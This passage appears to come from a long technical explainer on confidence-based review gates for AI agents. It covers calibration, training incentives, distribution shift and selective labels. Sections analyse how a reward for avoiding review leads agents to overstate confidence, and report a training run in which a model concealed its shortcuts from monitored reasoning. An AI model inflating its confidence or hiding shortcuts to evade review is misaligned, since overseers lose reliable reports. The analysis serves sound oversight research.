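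This is difficult to study because a run of 50 steps may take many minutes and produce only one label, success or failure. Researchers can attach that label to every step to get more data, but then a score may appear to predict failure when it only reflects how long the run has lasted. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, predicted the outcome of recorded runs in three simulated environments using only the step number and the length of the output. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.86, presumably because failing runs last longer. The stated confidence of the untrained agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. Lin and colleagues likewise found, with four models and up to 50 steps, that stated confidence did not consistently predict failure better than a count of the steps.

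A score can also reflect how hard a task is but not how well the agent is doing it. After Hathidara trained the agent to predict its outcomes, the agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such a score can be used to send hard tasks to a person from the start, but it won't catch the one refund in a hundred where the agent misreads an ordinary order.

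### What the agent's tools return

Tools change an agent's confidence, and whether it rises or falls seems to depend on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model (Qwen2.5-3B) factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a tool that runs Python code. They then compared the model's confidence across conditions, using only the questions it got wrong in all of them.

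Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of questions, its average confidence in them rose from 0.88 without the tool to 0.95 when it had been trained to search, and on another from 0.86 to 0.97. Running code lowered that confidence, from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.89 on three sets of mathematics problems.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, which signals to the agent that something is wrong. A search almost always returns some text, which usually shares words with the question whether or not it contains the answer. The agent therefore gets no signal that its conclusion is wrong, and searching may itself make the answer seem well researched.

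This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the tasks, because the researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The benefit of code was also modest, and a confidence of 0.87 in a wrong answer would still pass many gates.

Confidence can still be useful when agents search. Li and colleagues' agents were also overconfident, with an average final confidence of 65% and a calibration error of 0.34. But their confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones well, because it tended to rise at the end of successful runs and fall slightly at the end of failed ones.

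Code can also run without errors and produce a worthless conclusion, as often happens in statistics. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers ran it 100 times on each dataset, then another 100 times after shuffling every column to remove any real relationships.

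The agent's answers varied between runs. For every dataset, at least one run on the real data supported answering yes, but for six of the 11, the runs taken together did not. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship. In some of these runs it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

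Rewolinski and colleagues then had a supervising agent read the code and conclusion of a run. They asked it how many of 100 reruns that made slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, regardless of the actual share.

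Part of the mismatch may come from the test, because some reruns used scrambled column names or a leading statement in the prompt, and these conditions differed somewhat from what the supervising agent had been asked to imagine. The study also measures whether a conclusion is stable, and a stable conclusion can still be wrong. But an agent might be expected to notice instability from its own code, and the estimates were worst on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

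### Why rescaling cannot supply discrimination

If an agent is overconfident, a company can correct its scores against past results. Suppose 60% of the actions the agent scored at 0.90 turned out right. The company replaces 0.90 with 0.60 and replaces every other score with the success rate of the actions that received it, so the corrected scores are necessarily calibrated on those past cases. Developers usually fit a smooth increasing curve that turns each old score into a new one, commonly using Platt scaling or temperature scaling.

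AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and an increasing curve never changes the order of any two:

$$s_i>s_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f(s_i)>f(s_j).$$

AUROC therefore stays the same, and the gate doesn't improve. An action clears a threshold $t$ after rescaling exactly when its old score clears $f^{-1}(t)$, so the company could have let the same actions through by moving the old threshold.

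One small exception is that if actions given 0.80 confidence succeed more often than actions given 0.90, a correction that swaps their order will raise AUROC. But this only makes better use of information already in the score. No correction based on the score alone can separate a right action from a wrong one when both have the same score.

An agent might propose 100 changes to a database, of which 70 are right. It gives 50 changes a confidence of 0.95 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.85, but 35 are right in each group. The company corrects both scores to 0.70, which makes calibration perfect. But the score is as useless for a gate as the flat 0.80 was for the ten refunds. Because every change now has the same score, the gate either runs all 100, including the 30 wrong ones, or sends all 100 to a person.

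The correction is still worth making because the cost rule can now show whether reviewing every change is cheaper than reviewing none. With the original scores, a company with a threshold of 0.80 would have run all 100 changes, expecting about 10 to be wrong.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still do little to separate successes from failures. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's estimates of finished patches, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was still only 0.58. The corrected estimates must therefore mostly lie near the 35% average, and a gate at 0.90 would probably send every patch to a person. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a corrected score based on token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52 for one model on Python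 tasks.

The same distinction applies to the bug hunt. It lowered GPT's estimates by about 0.11 on successful patches and 0.12 on failed ones, so the better calibration came from a general drop that rescaling could have produced without a bug hunt. Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 on successes and 0.16 on failures, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. Those two agents may have found real faults, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

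### Scores from the whole run or from inside the model

Better discrimination requires new information, such as the record of the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu built a calibrator that turns the token probabilities from every step into 48 measurements. These include changes in confidence between steps, fluctuations within a step, features of the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A simple statistical model (logistic regression), trained on past runs, combines the measurements into a probability of success.

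The table compares the agents' stated confidence with a version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful measurements. The benchmarks are sets of short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
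|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are useful for a gate. On the third, the calibration error almost disappears but AUROC barely changes. That drop in calibration error is the most impressive result in the table but probably the least useful, because a calibrator that gave every question the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy, would also have a very low calibration error.

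The method takes little compute, and it worked with between 100 and 400 labelled runs, where larger neural networks gave erratic results. It needs token probabilities, which some model providers don't supply. A calibrator fitted to one kind of task may also do badly on another. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on completed runs, so the results don't show how well it would work before a payment in the middle of a task.

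Confidence estimates can also come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained on short answers had an AUROC of 0.88. Mammen and colleagues tested a probe on agents that worked for up to ten turns on command-line, database and Python tasks. Their probe averages the activations from the end of each action over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and predicts success from those. They also tested a method that measures how much the activations change between steps.

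There were nine comparisons, one for each combination of three models and three kinds of task. The average AUROC was 0.55 for token probabilities, 0.70 for Zhang and colleagues' calibrator, 0.70 for the movement of the activations and 0.76 for the probe. The probe beat the calibrator in eight of the nine. So the activations seem to hold information that the token probabilities lack, but at an AUROC of 0.76, a failed run still gets a higher score than a successful one in about a quarter of pairs.

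Mammen and colleagues tested the probe on small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and did not compare it with stated confidence. They ran each task once, so the probe may have learned to recognise hard tasks more than bad attempts. The probe adds almost no computing time, and in principle it could score every action before it runs. But the reported results average over a whole run, and early in a task there would be fewer actions to average. A company also cannot use the probe with a closed model.

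### Are more capable models better calibrated?

Some agents do, but more capable agents aren't reliably better calibrated. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, all three overestimates were 2 to 3 points larger.

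The stronger models' smaller overestimates may mostly reflect better performance on the tasks rather than better self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of the tasks, Tmax-9B 55% and Qwen3.5-9B 42%. Adding each model's overestimate to its success rate gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. These predictions differed by only 9 points, compared with 31 for the success rates. A model that always predicts about 80% becomes better calibrated as it gets better at the tasks, and becomes overconfident again on harder ones.

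Discrimination also varies widely. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models assessed their own progress when controlling agents that act through a body. The models were generally overconfident, and the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. In every model, confidence was less informative about whether the latest step had changed anything than about overall task progress. This is a problem for gates on single actions, because they depend on judgements about single steps.

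Two frontier models with fairly similar accuracy can also differ sharply in how well their confidence matches it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), agents answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. The folder held either only the documents needed for the answer or those plus many irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6 Sol typically reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy without the irrelevant documents and slightly too high with them.

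The table applies a gate at 0.90 to the answers with a stated confidence.

| Model and folder | Answers passed | Wrong among them | Answers sent to a person | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, small folder | 123 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Fable 5, small folder | 97 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 81 | 9 | 37 | 14 |

The exact counts are uncertain because there were only 41 questions and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the full folder, Fable 5 ran out of its search budget on 55% of the questions and had to answer anyway, which may explain some of its lower confidence there.

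Even so, the difference in the small folder is large, and that explanation applies to neither model there. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol with this gate would have sent no answers for review and let 21 wrong ones through. With Fable 5 and the same threshold, a person would have checked about a fifth of the answers, and nearly a third of those would have been wrong.

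## Does training reward agents for overstating their confidence?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had similar accuracy but very different confidence, which suggests that overconfidence depends partly on how developers train a model. Under some scoring methods, an agent scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. But if the agent also gets even a small reward for avoiding review, honest reporting no longer scores best. Ordinary training often doesn't score the stated confidence.

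### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and the actual outcome into a penalty. Statisticians call the rule proper if an agent gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its true chance of success. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance is $p$ and the agent reports $q$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ otherwise, so the expected penalty is

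$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The agent's reported confidence $q$ doesn't affect the last term, so the agent does best by setting $q=p$. If the true chance is 0.70, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and about 0.27 for reporting 0.95.

Some scoring rules that look as reasonable as a squared penalty reward overstated confidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the agent's reported confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. Under this rule, the agent does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely than not to succeed.

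### A small bonus for avoiding review

Now suppose the agent also earns a bonus $b$ whenever its report reaches the threshold $t$ and nobody has to review the action. If its true chance is below $t$, the cheapest report that earns the bonus is $t$ itself, which adds $(t-p)^2$ to the expected penalty. Overstating therefore pays when $(t-p)^2<b$, or

$$p>t-\sqrt{b}.$$

With $b=0.04$ and a threshold of 0.95, $\sqrt{b}$ is 0.20, so the agent reports 0.95 for every action with a true chance between 0.75 and 0.95. If the true chance is 0.76, the agent loses 0.036 in reward by exaggerating but gains 0.04. Outside that range, it still gets the most reward by reporting the true chance.

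A bonus of 0.04 is small compared with the largest Brier penalty, which is 1, but it rewards the agent for reporting 0.95 when an action's true chance of success is anywhere between 0.75 and 0.95. The width of that range is the square root of the bonus, so cutting the bonus to a quarter only halves the range, to between 0.85 and 0.95. With the original bonus, if the true chances are spread evenly across the range, the actions that the agent raises to 0.95 fail 15% of the time instead of the 5% that score implies. A random audit of passed actions could expose this, but rescaling the scores couldn't fix it, because actions with true chances of 0.76 and 0.94 now have the same score.

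Agents can come to overstate their confidence without any intent to deceive. A developer might try several prompts and keep the one that produces the fewest approval requests, or train the agent on ratings from users who dislike interruptions. Either choice favours versions of the agent that report higher confidence, even though nobody added a bonus for it to the reward. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the approval threshold, as long as reports above it lead to better ratings.

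Training can encourage overstated confidence when it rewards the agent for fewer reviews without also penalizing errors. Suppose the developer sets a penalty of $c_l$ for each review and $c_w$ for each wrong action that takes effect. With a perfect reviewer, the agent then gains from skipping review only when $p$ exceeds $1-c_l/c_w$, the threshold from the cost rule, so it has no reason to exaggerate its confidence. But reviews can be counted immediately, while errors may take weeks to surface, so a developer can easily end up counting only the reviews.

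### What ordinary training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pre-training). They then train it to follow instructions and solve tasks (post-training), often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The pre-training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, is a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this penalty tends to produce calibrated models, at least in a weak sense. If a model's higher probabilities were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, and training should find that improvement.

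Post-training can undo the calibration a model gains in pre-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but lost some of that calibration after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with proper scoring rules, were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers without such a rule. The loss can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.21 for GPT-4o, which a correction based on a small pre-trained model cut to 0.07.

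Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who optimise for these benchmarks favour models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. One is SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails, and an agent gets no credit for warning that its patch may not work.

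They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a model loses nine points for a mistake, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model has no reason to decline a question, but it could honestly report 30% confidence in its guess without lowering its score.

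### Rewarding calibration

In practice, a model's stated confidence does not stay reliable when training does not score it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions. One version of the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another received the same reward minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. They then tested both versions on the same kind of question and on six other question sets.

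| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on the questions used for training, but only because accuracy rose. In both settings, the model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 and its AUROC is at chance, as one would expect if it reported about 100% confidence in every answer. On the new tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

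The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right earns an average of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ per question, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn exactly 0.

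Training with the Brier penalty improved calibration more than prompting did. Asking the right-or-wrong model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. But the Brier-trained model's AUROC of 0.69 is modest, and the right-or-wrong model's token probabilities did slightly better on the original task, at 0.72. On new tasks, the Brier-trained model was still overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

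### Scoring each step against the final outcome

A single step in a long task often has no right answer to check it against, since many routes may lead to the goal. Hathidara therefore trained an agent to predict whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agent was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and it played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. During training it made six attempts at each task, and with every action it stated the attempt's chance of success. Each stated chance earned a reward based on its Brier score against the attempt's final outcome.

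Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent still solved about 20% of its tasks. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The first three steps of each attempt are better evidence that the agent learned something useful. AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of them with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, which is up from 49% but still far too low for a gate at 0.95.

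The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent reported a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step every time. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Hathidara attributes this to tasks where all six attempts ended the same way. When all six failed, training lowered the agent's confidence at every step of that task, including the first.

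The agent had more trouble telling which attempts at the same task would fail. On the first three steps, its AUROC for this was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent improved at this in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

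The experiment also shows how an extra reward can distort a scoring rule that rewards honest reports. To keep reports from collapsing to 0 or 1, one version added a bonus of $0.4q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q=0.5$. This bonus shifts the best report from $p$ to $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with no chance of success earns the most reward by reporting 0.14. At the average success rate of 0.057, the best report overstates the agent's chances by about 0.13. The measured calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.054 for a version that rewarded variation among the reports instead. Each version had only one training run, so the close match between 0.13 and 0.115 may be partly luck.

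### Penalising an admission

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and so to what the model disclosed. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without properly doing the task.

According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

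An agent that reports low confidence, like one that mentions taking a shortcut, discloses a problem and may be penalised for it. The agent can avoid the penalty by doing better work or by changing the report, and changing the report is usually easier. A company that penalises escalations could therefore get fewer of them without getting fewer errors.

The Gemini run is only partly analogous, because its penalty didn't reward accurate disclosure and it measured what the model wrote about its shortcuts, not its stated confidence. A developer who knows the outcomes can penalise overstatement, and the experiments with Brier penalties lowered confidence where it had been too high. The Gemini run is a good reason not to penalise low confidence, but a weak argument against training agents to report confidence accurately.

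Such training needs true outcomes, and a deployed agent may have only the reviewer's decisions to learn from. If the company counts every approved action as a success, the agent learns to predict approval. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being right, and the reviewer approves all right actions but stops only 60% of wrong ones. The chance of approval is $0.70+0.30\times0.40=0.82$, so the agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 0.82. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of wrong actions, the best report is 0.96, and the action passes a 0.95 gate without review.

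## What happens to the gate when the work changes?

Even if a company trains its agent on true outcomes and checks the agent's confidence against thousands of past cases, the gate can let too much through if the work then changes. For the shop in the refund example, this distribution shift could come from new products, a shorter return window or a newer model.

### Which changes matter

A gate depends on calibration, discrimination and the cost of an error, and different changes affect different parts of this.

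| Change | Calibration | Discrimination | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of request | Usually gets worse | Often gets worse | May change |
| Different mix of familiar requests | Gets worse if the score was right only on average | Same within each kind of request | Same within each kind of request |
| New tool or policy | Gets worse if the right answers change | Gets worse if the right answers change | May change on its own |
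| Hostile input | Gets worse | Can fall below chance | Usually rises |
| Updated model | Can move either way | Can move either way | Same |

A change in the mix of requests can break an agent's calibration even if it handles each kind as well as before. Suppose it reports 0.95 for every refund and is right on 98% of ordinary returns and 80% of warranty claims. It is right 95% of the time when there are five returns for every claim, but only 89% of the time when there are equal numbers of each. Longer tasks can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues found that agents were overconfident late in a run, but averaging over all the steps hid this.

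A policy change can make a previously correct action wrong. If the shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30 but the agent's instructions still list 60, the agent will refund a 45-day-old purchase as confidently as before. A new tool may make errors more harmful without making them more frequent, for example if a new payment system sends money instantly and the old one allowed a day to cancel. The confidence threshold should then rise, even though the agent's confidence hasn't changed.

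Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, decline school science questions, and set a threshold meant to keep errors to 10% of its answers. At that threshold, 7.3% of its answers were wrong with the original prompt, 7.8% with a more formal wording, and 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Refitting the threshold to the reasoning prompt cut errors to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

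Attackers look for requests that pass the gate, so the wrong actions they cause are concentrated where the agent's confidence is highest. A fraudster who finds a style of forged receipt that the agent approves with 0.98 confidence will use it again, probably for the most expensive items.

A model update can reverse how a score relates to success. Before Hathidara trained an agent on recorded runs, the certainty of its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, that certainty had an AUROC of 0.40 in one environment and 0.43 in another. Values below 0.5 mean that higher certainty tended to go with failure, so a gate that still relied on it would have favoured steps from failing runs.

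Many scores hold up much better when the model changes. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether other models' answers are right. Its average AUROC was 0.86 on the models whose answers it had trained on and 0.81 on thirteen others, including GPT-6 Astra. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that a calibrator usually kept working after the model it served was trained further, but it worked less well when the model's internal representations had changed more.

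Good average results can hide a bad case, however. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) evaluates a predictor that uses the start of a coding agent's run to estimate how the run will end. Cao trained it on some agents and applied it to others. Its calibration typically differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points between two unfamiliar agents. But its predictions of success for GPT-5-mini were about 14 points too high, and its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high. In a gate, the first error would let bad work through and the second would waste reviewers' time. Neither pattern was confirmed on a second benchmark, so they may not be lasting traits of the two models.

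### Why an unfamiliar case can look safe

A request that looks ordinary but differs in one important detail is more dangerous than one that looks strange, because the agent may well report low confidence on the strange one. Suppose the shop starts selling other companies' goods, and those companies must approve their own refunds. A request about a broken lamp has the same kind of photo, order number and complaint as the kettle request, and only the seller's name is different. The agent may treat it like the thousands of refunds it has handled and report a confidence of 0.97.

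In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied how familiarity affects confidence in factual answers. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. In roughly 40% to 70% of its errors, depending on the topic, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) named a person or place better known than the correct one. For example, a model might name a film's better-known producer instead of its director.

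The association that produces the wrong answer can also raise the model's confidence in it. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. It nearly vanished for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace. For them, the model mostly answered with a few well-known cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with 79% for films. The link between association and confidence in wrong answers didn't weaken as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

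These results concern short facts and token probabilities, so the effect on an agent's stated confidence may differ. But research on Claude's internals is consistent with them. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic found Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that internal signals of a "known entity" can override this, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer a question about an invented man, Michael Batkin, until the researchers added signals of familiarity.

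### How well confidence carries over to new tasks

Researchers measured this problem before language models became agents. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted photographs, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. On the shifted advertising data, the rescaled predictions scored worse than the original ones. Most classifiers trained on handwritten digits were also highly confident about images that weren't digits.

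Averaging several separately trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A company that rents one large model can't easily copy this. Repeated answers from the same model are a poor substitute because they all come from the same training.

Zhang and colleagues built a calibrator that estimates an agent's chance of success from token probabilities over a whole run, and tested whether it works on tasks it wasn't fitted to. The table compares it with a calibrator fitted to the new task. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam.

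| Moved from | Moved to | Calibration error, fitted there | Calibration error, moved | AUROC, fitted there | AUROC, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

The two failures need different repairs. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration collapsed but the ranking didn't change, so a sample of labelled runs would be enough to correct the scores. On GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling can't fix. A task's subject was a poor guide to whether the calibrator would transfer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it transferred to StrategyQA because StrategyQA and the original task both have short answers in a fixed format.

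Fitting the calibrator to more varied tasks helped somewhat. On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require tools, a version fitted to seven sets of questions had a lower calibration error than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). *Pinocchio*'s ranking held up better on new benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.875 on those left out of training and 0.877 on those included. That is good evidence that discrimination can carry over to new tasks, but a gate set at 0.95 also requires that a score of 0.95 still correspond to the same probability of success.

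Other studies of question answering also found partial transfer. The method in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cut calibration error by about 14 percentage points on average when moved to different questions, but hardly changed the ranking. It transferred worst to and from a set with many obscure subjects. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one variant had very low calibration error on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a model trained to state its confidence on mathematics was better calibrated than its rivals on factual and science questions, but still noticeably miscalibrated.

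### From 270 errors to 756

In the earlier payment example, 9,000 payments passed at a confidence of 0.97, and with a calibrated agent 270 of them were wrong. Now suppose a new type of payment replaces 20% of the passed ones. The agent still reports 0.97 for these, but only 70% are right. The number of errors becomes

$$7{,}200\times0.03+1{,}800\times0.30=216+540=756.$$

At 200 per wrong payment, the damage rises from 54,000 to 151,200. The review queue looks the same, and the share of payments sent to review, the average confidence and the reviewer's rejection rate are unchanged, so a dashboard built on these figures would not show the increase.

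Reviewing all 9,000 passed payments would cost 90,000 and, with a catch rate of 0.6, prevent 90,720 of damage, so the company would barely break even. Reviewing only the 1,800 new payments would cost 18,000 and prevent 64,800. The company gains far more from knowing where the errors are than from knowing the overall error rate. The company may be able to recognise the new payments from a supplier code without labels, but it needs labels to find out that the agent handles them badly.

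### Labels from one side of the threshold

Recalibrating every month would not solve the problem, because people check only the escalated payments, so all the labels come from below the threshold. In the example, the company has 1,000 labelled payments at 0.80, and 800 of them are right. Refitting the scores on this data confirms that 80% of payments scored 0.80 are right, but it gives no information about payments scored 0.97.

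If $a$ is the accuracy of the passed payments, overall accuracy is

$$0.1\times0.80+0.9a.$$

Since $a$ could be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy could be from 8% to 98%. Reviewing ten times as many payments from the same queue would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range for $a$. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the same point about the risk of large losses. When outcomes are observed selectively, a range of risks fits the data equally well. Narrowing that range takes either new outcomes or extra assumptions.

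Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail and lending. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. With a gate, the labels are missing for the actions that went ahead. Those actions do have outcomes, but the company may learn of them months later through complaints, and customers who received too much money rarely complain.

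*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. A common correction gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to get a label. If a kind of payment has a 10% chance of review, each reviewed one counts ten times. Payments above a fixed confidence threshold are never reviewed, so there are no labelled ones to weight.

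An algorithm that learns the threshold during use can have the same blind spot, even if it starts as cautiously as the one Saketos and colleagues designed. Their analysis assumes that the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If the new payments arrive after the algorithm has learned to pass payments at 0.97 confidence, it may pass them all and get no labels to correct it.

Learning about passed actions therefore requires reviewing some that the threshold would have let through without review. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied a system that gets feedback only when it refers a case instead of deciding it. Over $T$ cases, their method can keep mistakes to about $T^{\mu}$ if it makes about $T^{1-\mu}$ more referrals than the error-free rule that refers the fewest cases, for any $\mu$ above 0 and up to 1. With 10,000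 cases, that means roughly 100 mistakes and 100 extra referrals, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra referrals, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that this dependence on $T$ can't be improved, and the result holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. A random audit of passed actions is a simpler way to get the missing labels.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods can guarantee a limit on errors even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. In the basic version, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a company has 99 past cases and scores each by how poorly the right answer fitted the model's output. If a new case comes from the same source, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than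 the 90th-lowest past score, so a set of all the answers that score no higher than that past score will contain the right one at least 90% of the time.
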